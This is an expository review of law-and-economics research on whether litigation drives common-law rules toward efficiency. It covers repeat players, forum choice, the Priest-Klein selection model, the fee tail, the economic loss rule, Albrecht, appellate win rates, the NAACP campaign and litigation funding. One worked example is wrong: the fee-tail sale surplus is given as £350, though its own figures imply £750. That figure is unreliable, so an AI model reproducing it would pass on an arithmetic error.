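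### Lawyers as repeat players

Most accident victims never sue again, but their lawyers go on to handle other victims' cases. Galanter considered whether specialist lawyers might therefore pursue good rules on behalf of all victims, but saw an ethical obstacle. A company's lawyer may advise it to drop one case to protect its position in others, whereas a victim's lawyer ethically cannot ask a client to give up a good claim for the sake of future victims.

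In *The Role of Lawyers in Changing the Law*, Rubin and Bailey (1994) argued that American plaintiffs' lawyers had nevertheless become an effective interest group. In *Public Choice and Tort Reform* (2004), Rubin described how their trade association worked. It gave members data, advice on tactics, and documents that other lawyers had obtained from defendants. These benefits gave lawyers a reason to join and helped them win individual cases and useful precedents. Lawyers could also choose cases with a good chance of changing the law. Selecting cases this way partly avoids Galanter's ethical obstacle, because lawyers can decline to take on a client even though they must not sacrifice one they already represent.

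Lawyers' interests also differ from those of victims. Suppose a clear rule makes a firm pay a victim 100 after an accident, without a dispute. Under a vague rule, the victim still receives 100 on average, but each side spends 20 on lawyers. The victim and the firm are each 20 worse off, and the lawyers receive 40. Galanter expected lawyers to support reforms that helped their clients but kept the outcome of claims uncertain.

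Defence lawyers benefit from costly litigation too. Rubin reports that by 2004 they had earned $21 billion from asbestos cases, slightly more than the $20 billion earned by plaintiffs' lawyers. Insurers have mixed interests, because greater liability raises the cost of existing claims but later lets them sell more insurance.

Rubin and Bailey also offered some statistical evidence on the doctrine of privity, which had prevented injured consumers from suing a manufacturer unless they had bought the product directly from it. States with more lawyers per head abandoned the doctrine sooner. That fits their theory, but these states may have differed in other ways, such as by having more commerce and more disputes about products.

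Rubin believed that many of these changes were inefficient, because consumers pay for manufacturers' liability through higher prices and might prefer cheaper products with less compensation. Landes and Posner were among the few economists who defended modern accident law.

Business groups eventually organised in response. This was harder for them than for the lawyers, because product cases often depend on details that matter to only one firm, such as the position of a car's fuel tank. They found shared interests in procedure and the size of awards. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, should rarely be more than nine times the actual damages.

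### Plaintiffs who choose their court

Precedents can become one-sided even if neither party cares about future cases. In *Litigation and the evolution of legal remedies*, Fon and Parisi (2003) assume that both sides have equal stakes but judges differ in how willing they are to expand liability. Plaintiffs decide whether and where to sue, and they sue only if they expect to gain.

Suppose a new kind of claim is worth 100 and costs 40 to pursue. One judge would accept it with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.2. A plaintiff expects to gain 20 before the first judge and to lose 20 before the second, so every plaintiff chooses the first. On average, six out of ten claims succeed. If each judge heard half of the claims, four out of ten would. As favourable precedents accumulate, the second judge may feel bound to follow them. Once the probability that the second judge accepts the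 claim rises above 0.4, plaintiffs can expect to gain there too.

Fon and Parisi found that this process steadily expands legal remedies. Depoorter and Rubin note a later argument that the effect is weaker in countries where judges do not sign their opinions, because plaintiffs cannot easily tell which judges favour them.

Plaintiffs' choices can also narrow the law. Fon and colleagues write a plaintiff's expected return from a lawsuit as:

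R = pW − (1 − p)L − C

Here p is the chance of winning, W is the award, L is what the plaintiff would lose from an unfavourable judgment and C is the cost of the suit. If W is 300, L is 100 and C is 20, a suit is worthwhile when p is above 0.3. A plaintiff with a 0.35 chance will sue, although courts will reject almost two-thirds of such claims. If judges follow the majority of past decisions, these defeats will make it harder for later plaintiffs to win. Large awards may therefore encourage so many weak claims that the remedy shrinks.

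The law's direction thus depends partly on whether plaintiffs can find a judge likely to accept a new claim. Whether accepting the claim would be efficient has no effect on that direction in either model.

### Zywicki: the courts' own incentives

These theories explain why litigants want to influence the law, but not why courts let them succeed. In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* (2003), Zywicki argues that changes in the courts made it more worthwhile to pursue favourable precedents. He assumes that the common law was once efficient and became less so, and adds to Rubin's account of litigants rather than rejecting it.

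One change was that courts began to treat precedent as more binding. Zywicki measures the demand for a rule by multiplying its yearly value by the number of years it is likely to last. In the earlier example, the difference between the two rules might be worth 50 a year to the firm. Ignoring interest, that amounts to 1,000 if a precedent lasts for 20 years, but only 100 if courts are likely to abandon it after two.

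| Victim's chance of winning | Least the victim will accept | Most the firm will pay if the precedent lasts 20 years | Most the firm will pay if it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | Nothing, so they go to trial | 30, so they settle |
| 0.7 | 50 | 290, so they settle | 110, so they settle |

With weak precedent, the firm settles both kinds of case instead of taking only the weak claims to court. But then neither kind produces a ruling, so courts have no opportunity to adopt the efficient rule either.

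This idea has some support from outside the courts. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, a study of a British ombudsman scheme for complaints against firms, tentatively concludes that repeat players are less able to play for rules in informal proceedings, where the standards are usually indeterminate.

Zywicki also emphasises that parties were traditionally free to contract around a common-law rule, since an interest group gains little from a rule its opponents can avoid. This protection weakened as courts became less willing to enforce such contracts.

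The last part of Zywicki's explanation is competition among courts. England once had several courts with overlapping powers, and a litigant who disliked the rules in one could often go to another. Zywicki argues that this limited how much any group could gain by influencing a single court. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, points out that the plaintiff chose the court and judges received a fee for each case, so courts competed by making the law more favourable to plaintiffs. Unlike strangers, merchants could guard against this bias.

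## Are inefficient rules litigated more often and replaced by better ones?

Priest expected parties to litigate inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, whereas Landes and Posner expected parties either to leave inefficient rules alone or to entrench them by litigating. Litigation can improve the law without help from judges only if inefficiency leads parties to litigate a rule more often and the resulting decisions tend to replace it with a better one. Evidence for one condition is not evidence for the other, because parties could challenge an inefficient rule every year and courts could uphold it every time.

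### Uncertainty as a cause of trials

Priest soon doubted the 1977 argument. According to Hylton's *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (2005), Priest argued in 1980 that the disputes most likely to reach judgment are those whose outcome is hardest to predict, and that such cases push the law in no particular direction. Priest and Klein modeled this idea in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

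*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model by placing every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Suppose a driver who takes a certain bend at more than 40 mph must pay for any accident. A court would discover the true speed, but before trial each side has only its own estimate, with a standard error of 5 mph.

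If the plaintiff's estimate is 40 mph and the defendant's is 35 mph, the plaintiff sees an even chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 per cent. On a claim of $100,000, the 34-point difference is worth $34,000. If a trial would cost the two sides $20,000, they go to court. If the estimates are instead 30 and 25 mph, the two sides are still 5 mph apart, but the plaintiff sees about a 2 per cent chance of winning and the defendant about 0.1 per cent. The difference is worth only about $2,000, so they settle.

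Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard. If the parties have equal stakes and predict outcomes accurately, about half of the tried cases fall on each side of the standard, so plaintiffs win about half. If the limit were raised to 50 mph, the trials would involve drivers who went about 50 mph, and plaintiffs would still win about half.

The size of the claim still matters in this model, so Priest's earlier mechanism still operates. But a difference in clarity can easily outweigh a difference in efficiency. Suppose that a vague but efficient rule leads to 100 accidents a year, and the parties disagree enough to go to trial in 40 per cent of them. A clear but inefficient rule leads to 200 accidents a year, but only 5 per cent go to trial. The efficient rule then produces 40 trials a year, compared with 10 for the inefficient one.

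In Priest's 1977 model, the judge in every trial can choose between two rules. But in the 1984 model, most trials are only about whether the defendant complied with the existing rule, as when a court decides how fast someone drove without reconsidering the speed limit. A high trial rate may therefore create few opportunities to replace the rule.

Klerman and Lee find strong support for the claim that tried cases differ from settled ones, but only modest support for the prediction that plaintiffs win half of tried cases. Priest and Klein inferred from a trial rate of about 1 per cent that the other 99 per cent of American disputes settled, but a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20 per cent or lower. Partly for this reason, Chang and Hubbard applied the model to foreign court data in *Does the Priest and Klein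 Model Travel*. Klerman and Lee cite a related 2021 article by Chang and Hubbard among the many studies of win rates, nearly all of which found rates other than one half.

The evidence on Priest's link between larger claims and more trials is mixed. Leandra Lederman found that US Tax Court cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. But Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee examined confidential records from New York City lawyers who worked for a share of the award and found that high-value disputes were no more likely to be tried than low-value ones.

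Trial rates also vary with the type of plaintiff. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) found that, in more than 200,000 federal civil lawsuits, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than corporate ones and won less often. A rule that mostly affects individuals could therefore produce many trials whether or not it is efficient.

### When one side knows more than the other

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides are equally well informed. Hylton considers disputes in which one side knows whether the defendant broke the rule and the other does not. For example, an injured patient may not know whether the doctor was careless, but the doctor usually does.

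Let W be the chance that the doctor was careless. Let Q1 be the chance that a court wrongly clears a careless doctor, and Q2 the chance that it wrongly blames a careful one. The uninformed patient puts the chance of winning at:

W(1 − Q1) + (1 − W)Q2

If W is 0.4 and both kinds of error have a probability of 0.1, the patient estimates the chance of winning at 0.42. A careful doctor puts it at 0.1. With the same claim and legal costs as before, the difference between their estimates is worth $32,000, so the case goes to trial. A careless doctor puts the patient's chance at 0.9 and settles. Every trial in this example therefore involves a careful doctor, and patients win only 10 per cent of trials, although they would win 42 per cent if every dispute went to trial.

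This leaves out bargaining tactics. For example, a patient might take a doctor's refusal to settle as a sign that the doctor was careful, and drop the claim. Hylton's full model also includes random errors in each side's estimate, so some careless doctors go to trial, though fewer than careful ones.

A study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello fits this pattern. Klerman and Lee consider it perhaps the best test of whether selection occurs. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried malpractice claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims involving errors, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those without errors. Hylton also cites figures for lawsuits over defective products. Plaintiffs won 25 per cent of those based on accident law, where the manufacturer usually knows more about its own care, and 57 per cent of those based on contract, where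 it has no such advantage.

Informed parties with good cases therefore have a disproportionate influence on the law. As careful doctors keep winning, the courts build up a list of practices that are not negligent. Hylton suggests that this may explain why American courts judge doctors mainly by the customs of their profession. He thinks this rule is probably efficient because it gives doctors clear guidance and because market pressure already encourages them to adopt methods that keep the total cost of injuries and precautions low. His argument relies on how markets should behave rather than on measured costs.

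Hylton is more optimistic than Hadfield about courts seeing a skewed sample of cases, because the informed party brings useful knowledge into court. But private knowledge can make the law worse. If local lawyers know a judge's prejudices and an out-of-state company does not, the company will refuse settlements it should accept, and the resulting precedents will reflect those prejudices. Most defendants would learn from these defeats, but a company that rarely appears in that court might not.

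This matters for the 1977 argument because it means the law can move steadily in one direction even when neither inefficiency nor judicial bias is causing the change. Hylton finds no clear trend toward efficiency. The direction depends on who has the information and whether it concerns the facts of the case or the judge's failings.

### The fee tail: lawsuits that freed land

Property law offers a more direct link between inefficiency and litigation. In medieval England, land held in fee tail had to pass to the owner's lineal descendants. The owner could use the land but could not sell it outright, even to someone who would use it better.

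Judges at first weakened this restriction. According to *The growth of the "perpetual" entail* (Biancalana, 2009), a court held in 1281 that the holder could transfer the land as soon as he had a child. Parliament sought to change this in 1285 with the statute *De Donis Conditionalibus*. Landowners later got round the statute through a staged lawsuit known as a common recovery. Krapf (2021) cites *Taltarum's Case*, from 1472, as an early account of one.

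In a common recovery, the holder arranged for a friend or a buyer to sue for the land. The holder replied that a third person, often a minor court official with no land, had guaranteed the title. The guarantor accepted responsibility and then failed to defend the case. The court awarded the land to the friend and ordered the guarantor to compensate the heirs with land of equal value, which they never received. The friend could then return the land to the holder free of the restriction.

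Stake (2005), in *Evolution of Rules in a Common Law System*, uses the fee tail to support a variation on Rubin's and Priest's theory. Inefficient restrictions lead to inefficient uses of land, which give owners a reason to ask the courts for help and so give the courts more opportunities to remove the restrictions. Stake expects this drift toward efficiency to be stronger in property law than in accident law.

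One reason to agree is that a landowner gains directly from freeing a particular piece of land, while an accident victim who wins a better rule mostly helps future victims. The law professor Adam Hirsch raises this free-rider problem in *Evolutionary Theories of Common Law Efficiency* (2005), a reply to Stake. The problem applies to whoever paid for the first common recovery, but much less to the landowners who used the method afterwards.

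Hirsch's point about the structure of the courts is harder to answer. Lower courts cannot overrule a precedent, and most high courts choose which appeals to hear and filter out repetitive ones. If an inefficient rule leads to 100 challenges and an efficient one to 10, the high court may still hear each question only once. The extra litigation would then give the high court no more chances to replace the inefficient rule.

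Hirsch also doubts that litigants calculate the way they do in the models. People tend to overvalue rights they already have, so those who benefit from an inefficient rule may pay more than it is worth to settle a challenge. Overconfidence, by contrast, leads to trials. Hirsch thinks such biases make litigation more erratic and may slow the drift toward efficiency but do not reverse it, though whether they overwhelm it is an empirical question.

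The history of the fee tail supports Stake's first step better than his second. Restrictions on land brought owners to court, and courts let them escape those restrictions. But the courts left the rule itself in place, and Parliament replaced the staged lawsuit with a simple deed in 1833. Judges may also have had a motive unrelated to efficiency, because they earned fees from each case, as Klerman points out. Cronan (2023) argues in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that perpetual trusts, which many US states now allow, have since revived the problem that common recoveries once solved.

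Some escapes from the fee tail may have been inefficient. Suppose land is worth £400 to its present holder and £650 to the heirs, and a common recovery costs £50. If a neighbour offers £1,400, the sale creates £350 of value, which exceeds the £50 cost of the recovery. If the neighbour offers only £1,000, the sale moves the land to someone who values it less than the family does. The holder would still gain £550 by going to court, because the heirs bear the loss. Hirsch notes that the many people who created fees tail also valued the power to keep land in the family, and an economist who defines value by willingness to pay cannot ignore that. A better test would compare the prices or yields of restricted and unrestricted land.

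### The economic loss rule: 461 decisions without convergence

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) traced one rule through 461 appeal decisions in US state courts between 1970 and 2005. Posner is Richard Posner, whose textbook began the debate.

The economic loss rule prevents people from using accident law to recover a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue for negligence to recover the cost of reinstalling them, but can sue for any furniture the rain ruins. The rule's economic justification is that owners and builders can decide in a contract who bears such losses, and they know their business better than a judge does. Niblett and colleagues studied only construction disputes, where the two sides nearly always had a contract or could have made one.

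They considered three definitions of the efficient rule. On the strict view, courts should apply the rule without exceptions. On the middle view, they should allow only the exceptions that most states recognise, such as fraud. On the broad view, the right answer depends on details of each case that a researcher cannot see. The first two views predict that certain exceptions will become rarer over time, but no pattern in the data could refute the third.

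Courts applied the rule in 63 per cent of cases and a generally recognised exception in 25 per cent. In the remaining 12 per cent, they applied an idiosyncratic exception, one that other courts had rejected. The use of exceptions fell for about 20 years and then rose again. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10 per cent of cases by the mid-1990s and then also rose. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the article ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged on the middle view.

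States also moved in different directions. Colorado courts held that builders owed homeowners a duty outside their contract, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they did not. New York courts allowed exceptions in 16 per cent of cases and Californian courts in 53 per cent, although exceptions were becoming more common in New York and less common in California. Neither economic growth, nor the way states chose their judges, nor the judges' political views explained the differences.

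Some results suggest that experience helps. The five states with the most cases used idiosyncratic exceptions in 14 of 213 decisions (7 per cent), compared with 43 of 248 (17 per cent) in the other states. Within states that heard more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were more likely to use such exceptions than the later ones. This is the closest the study comes to showing that repeated litigation improves a rule. But the later increase also occurred in busy states, and four of the five busiest used an idiosyncratic exception in the last six years of the sample.

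These results are strong evidence against the claim that litigation leads all courts to the efficient rule. They are weaker evidence against Cooter and Kornhauser's version, which predicts a permanent mix of efficient and inefficient rules. But even that version does not easily explain the reversal, because if litigants and judges behave in the same way throughout, the share of efficient rules should approach its steady state smoothly. The construction industry had not changed much, so the reversal suggests that judges' behaviour had. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions in 18 per cent of cases between a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, and a strong defendant, but in only 7 per cent of cases between two strong parties, so sympathy for weak plaintiffs may be part of the explanation.

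The study cannot show whether inefficient rules lead to more lawsuits, because it has no count of the disputes that settled. The number of appeals rose over the period, but the search left out many early cases that did not mention the rule by name.

The study's strict view of efficiency comes from the theory of contracts, so it does not depend on which rules survived. The middle view is less independent, because it accepts an exception partly on the ground that most states have adopted it. The comparison between states avoids this problem. If building a house in Colorado is much like building one in Utah, opposite rules cannot both be efficient. A defender of the broad view could reply that the individual cases differed in ways the opinions did not mention, but even judges who knew the details often disagreed. They dissented in 19 per cent of the decisions that used idiosyncratic exceptions,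 compared with 9 per cent of those that used recognised ones.

### The *Albrecht* rule: rarely litigated, then overruled

In *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), the US Supreme Court made it illegal for a supplier to set a maximum price for its dealers. A newspaper publisher had tried to stop a carrier from charging customers more than the advertised price. Antitrust law rests on statutes, but Blair and Schafer (1987) argue in *Evolutionary Models of Legal Change and the Albrecht Rule* that these statutes are so vague that judges develop the law much as they develop the common law.

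Economists objected that the rule could hurt the customers it was supposed to protect. Suppose each copy of a newspaper costs 20 cents to produce, 100 households would take it if it were free, and each cent added to the price loses one customer. If the publisher and the carrier each choose their most profitable price, the publisher will charge the carrier 60 cents, the carrier will charge readers 80 cents, and 20 households will buy the paper. The publisher will earn $8 a day and the carrier $4. If the publisher could cap the retail price at 60 cents and charge the carrier 50, 40 households would buy the paper. The carrier would still earn $4, the publisher would earn $12, and readers would pay 20 cents less.

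According to Rubin's model, publishers should have kept challenging such a rule, but Blair and Schafer found that parties seldom litigated it. One likely reason is the cost of a failed challenge. A supplier had to break the law to test the rule, and a dealer who then sued successfully could collect three times the damages. If a new rule would save the supplier $1 million and the chance of winning is one in ten, the expected saving is only $100,000 before subtracting damages and legal fees. The supplier might do better to avoid the rule by employing its own delivery staff.

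The *Albrecht* rule lasted 29 years. In *State Oil Co. v. Khan*, a petrol station operator sued a supplier over a contract that removed any profit from charging above a suggested price. Posner, by then an appeal judge, criticised *Albrecht* severely but followed it, because only the Supreme Court could overrule it. It did so unanimously in 1997, drawing on economists' criticisms. Courts now consider whether a particular price cap harms competition.

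This history contradicts the claim that inefficient rules attract more litigation, but it supports the claim that courts replace them when they get the chance. It also has an advantage over the other histories. Economists published their objections long before the rule fell, so they could not have inferred that it was inefficient from its failure to survive. But their case was theoretical, and the 1968 Court worried about real possibilities, such as price caps too low for dealers to offer services that customers wanted.

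*Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* (Sokol, 2019) finds no general movement toward efficient rules in accident, bankruptcy, patent or corporate law. Antitrust is the exception, which Sokol attributes to its single goal, a single court at the top and the small number of major statutory changes over the past century. The Supreme Court's willingness to treat efficiency as the aim of antitrust law may explain more of this trend than any pressure from litigants. The lack of movement in other areas is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, since an area of law already in its steady state would not become more efficient either.

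### Negligence: efficiency inferred from a model

Miceli argues that negligence has survived in American accident law because it is efficient and parties therefore litigate it less. This explanation depends on a theoretical measure of efficiency, based on a model that compares the care each rule encourages injurers and victims to take.

Suppose that accidents at a level crossing cost motorists $200 a year for each daily train if nobody is careful. The railway can slow each train at a cost of $40, which reduces the loss to $120. If motorists also look both ways, at a cost of $20, the loss falls to $50. The total cost per train is $160 under strict liability, where only the railway takes care, and $110 under negligence, where both sides do.

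With ten trains a day, negligence saves $500 a year, but the saving disappears if the railway runs too many trains. If each extra train earns the railway $30 after the cost of slowing down but costs motorists $70, it wastes $40. Thirteen such trains would waste $520, and strict liability would become the cheaper rule. The model cannot say which rule is efficient without figures on how many extra trains run and how carefully motorists really behave. (People have reasons other than money to avoid being hit by a train.)

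Miceli derives his measure of efficiency from incentives, not from the fact that negligence lasted, so in one sense the measure is independent of survival. He applies the theory less strictly. He notes that courts moved back toward strict liability for defective products, links this change to a shift of interests in favour of accident victims, and cites scholars who see it as a bias against efficiency. If efficiency explains the areas where negligence survived and bias explains the area where it did not, the theory could fit almost any history.

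Hylton's model offers another explanation for the pattern that Horwitz attributed to judges who wanted to subsidise industry. In the model, injured people could not easily tell whether a large railway had been careless, so careful railways went to trial and won, while careless ones settled. The published decisions would then have favoured railways even if the judges did not. Settlement records could help to tell the explanations apart, because Hylton's holds only if careless railways settled more often than careful ones, and Miceli's only if parties litigated less under negligence than under strict liability.

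### The data that would decide the question

A direct test would need to follow similar disputes under two competing rules, in places that adopted them for reasons unrelated to efficiency. It would have to count disputes that settled as well as those that reached court. Insurance files and the kind of lawyers' records that Helland, Klerman and Lee used could supply some of these figures.

Researchers would also need to decide which rule was efficient before checking which one lasted. They could measure the cost of accidents, precautions and litigation before and after a legislature imposed a new rule. For contracts, they could look at the terms people choose when the law lets them choose. If most owners and builders wrote the economic loss rule into their contracts where the courts had rejected it, that would be good evidence that the rule suited them.

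The study would then have to separate ordinary trials from attempts to change the rule. Suppose it followed 20 states with an efficient rule and 20 with an inefficient one for several decades, and produced these figures:

| | Efficient rule | Inefficient rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents** | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| **Trials** | 400 | 450 |
| **Requests to a high court to change the rule** | 40 | 90 |
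| **States where the court changed the rule** | 4 | 9 |

Under the inefficient rule, 3 per cent of accidents go to trial, compared with 4 per cent under the efficient one, which seems to contradict Priest. But parties challenge the inefficient rule more than twice as often, and courts grant a tenth of the challenges to each rule. Nine states adopt the efficient rule and four abandon it, so the law improves as the 1977 argument predicts. If high courts had granted only 3 of the 90 challenges to the inefficient rule, perhaps because earlier failed challenges had entrenched it, the number of states with the efficient rule would have fallen from 20 to 19.

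## Do repeat players and funded lawsuits change the rules?

The view that law follows the parties with the most at stake combines three claims: stronger parties win more cases, they choose which cases set precedents, and the resulting rules are less efficient. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. A railway might win most of its appeals because it has good lawyers, without changing any rule. It might also change a rule and happen to make it more efficient.

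### Who wins on appeal

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, studied 5,904 decisions by 16 state supreme courts. Every five years from 1870 to 1970, they sampled 18 cases from each court. Judicial opinions seldom mention a party's wealth, so the researchers classified the parties by type. They assumed, for example, that a company was stronger than an individual and that a state government was stronger than a company.

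These courts upheld about 60 per cent of the decisions they reviewed, so whoever appealed would probably lose. To allow for this, Wheeler and colleagues calculated each type of party's "net advantage", the percentage of its own appeals that it won minus the percentage of its opponents' appeals against it that succeeded. Stronger parties won 42.0 per cent of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8 per cent of theirs, which gave the stronger parties a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points.

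The advantage varied widely. Large businesses had a net advantage of 16.3 points over small ones but only 1.8 points over individuals, which is hard to explain if resources alone decided cases. Landlords, creditors and employers had a net advantage of 9.3 points over tenants, debtors and employees.

One comparison suggests that the rule itself affects who wins. Employers had an advantage of 12.7 points when injured workers sued under accident law, but only 2.4 points under the workers' compensation system that replaced it. Wheeler and colleagues were not surprised, because the old rules favoured employers. The figures do not show that employers created those rules by choosing their cases well.

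Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, found larger differences in the federal appeal courts. The federal government won 51.3 per cent of its appeals, compared with 26.1 per cent for individuals. The study used a random sample of published decisions from every circuit between 1925 and 1988. Hurwitz and Kuersten (2012) report that the database for those years contains 15,325 cases.

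The table compares net advantages in these two studies with those from an earlier study of the US Supreme Court, which Songer and colleagues summarise. All figures are in percentage points.

| | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeal courts, 1925–1988 | US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal government** | No figure | +25.6 | +35.9 |
| **State governments** | +11.8 (with large cities) | +15.6 (with all local governments) | +11.2 |
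| **Large businesses** | +6.4 | No separate figure | −19.3 |
| **Other businesses** | +3.1 (all business organisations) | −2.8 (all businesses) | −11.9 |
| **Individuals** | −1.5 | −12.6 | −17.4 |

Much of the difference in the federal appeal courts came from cases against governments. Businesses had a net advantage of only 6.3 points over individuals, compared with the federal government's 34.5. Criminal appeals, which are often weak, explain part of the government's lead, but its advantage over individuals in civil cases was still 26.7 points.

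Songer and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for whether a case was criminal and which party's presidents had appointed most of the judges. They ranked appellants in four steps, from individuals to businesses, state governments and the federal government. Each step up multiplied the odds of winning by 1.39. If an individual's appeal had a 25 per cent chance of success, a similar appeal by the federal government would have about a 47 per cent chance.

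The U.S. Supreme Court does not fit this pattern. Large businesses did worse there than individuals, and poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. Success depended closely on the justices' ideology. Poor litigants did better when the Court was liberal, and businesses did better when it was conservative. The Philippine Supreme Court was another exception, since individuals tended to win more often than businesses or governments.

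*Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and colleagues, 2016) examines why stronger parties win, using case data and interviews with more than 60 federal appeals judges. It finds that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers contribute independently to their success.

The latest evidence on the Supreme Court again points to the judges. In *Ruling for the Rich*, Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz (2026) classified justices' votes in 1,782 cases from 1953 to 2022 by whether the outcome would directly shift resources to the party more likely to be wealthy. In the 1950s, Republican and Democratic appointees voted for the wealthier party about equally often, but by 2022 the estimated gap was 47 percentage points. The study measures wealth, not repeat play, so it cannot show whether experience in court matters.

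None of these results shows how the rules changed. Wheeler and colleagues recorded who won each appeal, but not whether the loser had persuaded the court to state its rule narrowly. They also left out appeals that settled, including any that a repeat player settled to avoid a precedent. And if parties settle the predictable cases, as Priest and Klein argued, a rule can strongly favour one side without raising that side's win rate.

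### Settling to keep a question out of court

Direct evidence that parties choose which cases set precedents comes mostly from individual disputes. One of the clearest examples began in 1989, when a school board in Piscataway, New Jersey, had to dismiss one of two equally senior teachers. The board dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white, and kept the Black teacher to preserve diversity. Taxman won in a federal appeals court, and the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the board's appeal.

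Civil rights groups feared that the Court would use the case to restrict affirmative action across the country. In November 1997, before the hearing, the board settled for $433,500. A coalition of these groups, which had no part in the dispute, paid about 70 per cent of the settlement, or roughly $300,000, to prevent a national precedent. The appeal court's decision remained binding in its own region.

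Something similar happened with housing discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed in 2011, and again in 2013, to decide whether people could sue over housing policies that disproportionately harmed minorities, without proving intent to discriminate. The city of St Paul withdrew the first case, and the parties settled the second. The Court finally allowed such claims in a Texas case in 2015, by five votes to four. Nobody can know whether it would have ruled differently in the earlier cases.

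Parties also pay to erase judgments for reasons unrelated to precedent. In *Neary v. Regents of the University of California* (1992), a rancher won a $7 million libel verdict against a university. During the appeal, the parties agreed to settle for $3 million if the court reversed the judgment, and California's Supreme Court allowed the reversal. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so the university must have had some other reason to want the judgment reversed.

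A refusal to settle is equally ambiguous. *Choosing Sides* (2024) compares corporate litigants to a monopolist that undercuts a new competitor to scare off others. A company that spends more fighting a claim than it would cost to settle may hope to discourage future plaintiffs, even if it has no interest in changing the law.

### The campaign against segregated schools

The NAACP's campaign against segregated education shows how an organisation can choose a series of cases. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed states to separate people by race if the facilities were equal. A direct challenge to that rule in the 1930s would probably have failed and might have strengthened it.

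Charles Hamilton Houston, who led the NAACP's legal work from the mid-1930s, started with graduate and professional schools. Many southern states had no law school for Black students, so the NAACP could win under the existing rule by showing that the state offered them nothing equal. A state that wanted to keep its law school segregated would have to build another for a handful of students. Judges also knew from experience what a good law school was like.

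The NAACP won its first major victory in 1936, when Maryland's highest court ordered the state university's law school to admit Donald Murray. Maryland did not take the case to the US Supreme Court, so the decision had no force in other states. The NAACP obtained a national precedent in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938). Missouri had offered to pay for Lloyd Gaines to study law in a neighbouring state, but the Supreme Court held that the state had to provide a legal education within its borders. The NAACP could plan a series of lawsuits, but it still depended on individual plaintiffs, and it had to abandon this case after Gaines disappeared in 1939.

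In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the NAACP challenged a separate law school that Texas had opened after Heman Sweatt sued for admission to the state university. The new school had five full-time professors for 23 students, or about one for every five, while the university's law school had 16 for 850, or about one for every 53. The Supreme Court still found the schools unequal, partly because the new one could not match the university's reputation or its influential alumni.

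The Court declined to reconsider *Plessy*, but this reasoning made it hard to see how any separate school could be equal. Four years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court unanimously held that segregation in public schools was unconstitutional.

The NAACP's campaign supports Galanter's hope that an organisation can act as a repeat player on behalf of one-shot parties. It also shows how challengers can avoid the entrenchment that Landes and Posner described. The NAACP began with cases it could win without overturning the rule, and each victory made the next challenge less risky.

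The NAACP's campaign does not show how much the choice of cases contributed to the result. None of the 1935 Supreme Court justices was still on the Court in 1954, so the change of judges may have mattered as much. The constitutional question was also about equal rights, and the NAACP did not choose its cases by comparing the total cost of different rules.

### Lawsuits paid for by investors

Unlike the NAACP's donors, third-party litigation funders expect a financial return. They pay a plaintiff's legal costs in exchange for a share of any payout. Common-law countries long prohibited this, for fear that wealthy outsiders would pay people to bring false claims. Australia's High Court accepted it for group claims in 2006. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Litigation funding and access to justice*, funders backed 46.2 per cent of Australian class actions in the five years to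 May 2017.

Funding could reduce the imbalance between one-shot and repeat players. *Whose Claim Is This Anyway?* (Steinitz 2011) calls funded plaintiffs "modified repeat players" and considers whether funders have their own reasons to play for rules. A funder can also spread its risks across many claims. Suppose a claim for $100,000 has a 30 per cent chance of success and would cost $20,000 to pursue. The expected profit is $10,000, but a plaintiff with few savings may not accept a 70 per cent chance of losing $20,000. A funder with a hundred such claims can expect to make about $1 million, which it would share with the plaintiffs.

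Mahari, Lera and Strub (2026), in *Litigation finance at trial*, reach a similar conclusion from a model based on patterns in US federal lawsuits. They find that funding enables high-risk cases that cautious law firms would decline, and that it increases spending on litigation. Funding could therefore help a one-shot party match a company's budget, and in Goodman's model, higher spending improves a plaintiff's chance of winning.

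But funders choose claims for their expected payout, which is a poor guide to whether a new rule would be efficient. Suppose the firm in the earlier example would lose $1 million from an unfavourable precedent, all of it paid to later victims, and a funder receives 40 per cent of whatever its clients recover. The funder would receive $400,000 from those later cases if it backed every victim, and $40,000 if it backed one in ten. In both cases, the firm would have much more at stake in the precedent than the funder.

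The funder could lose its stake in future cases if the precedent worked well. Suppose the firm responded to liability by spending $1 million on precautions that prevented all later accidents, avoiding $1.8 million of harm. The funder would then have no later claims to finance. It has a stake in future cases only if the firm keeps causing harm and paying for it. If the firm offered $290,000 to settle the present case, the funder would receive $116,000. A trial with a 70 per cent chance of winning $100,000 would bring it only $28,000 on average, before legal costs.

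### Citations and delays in Australia

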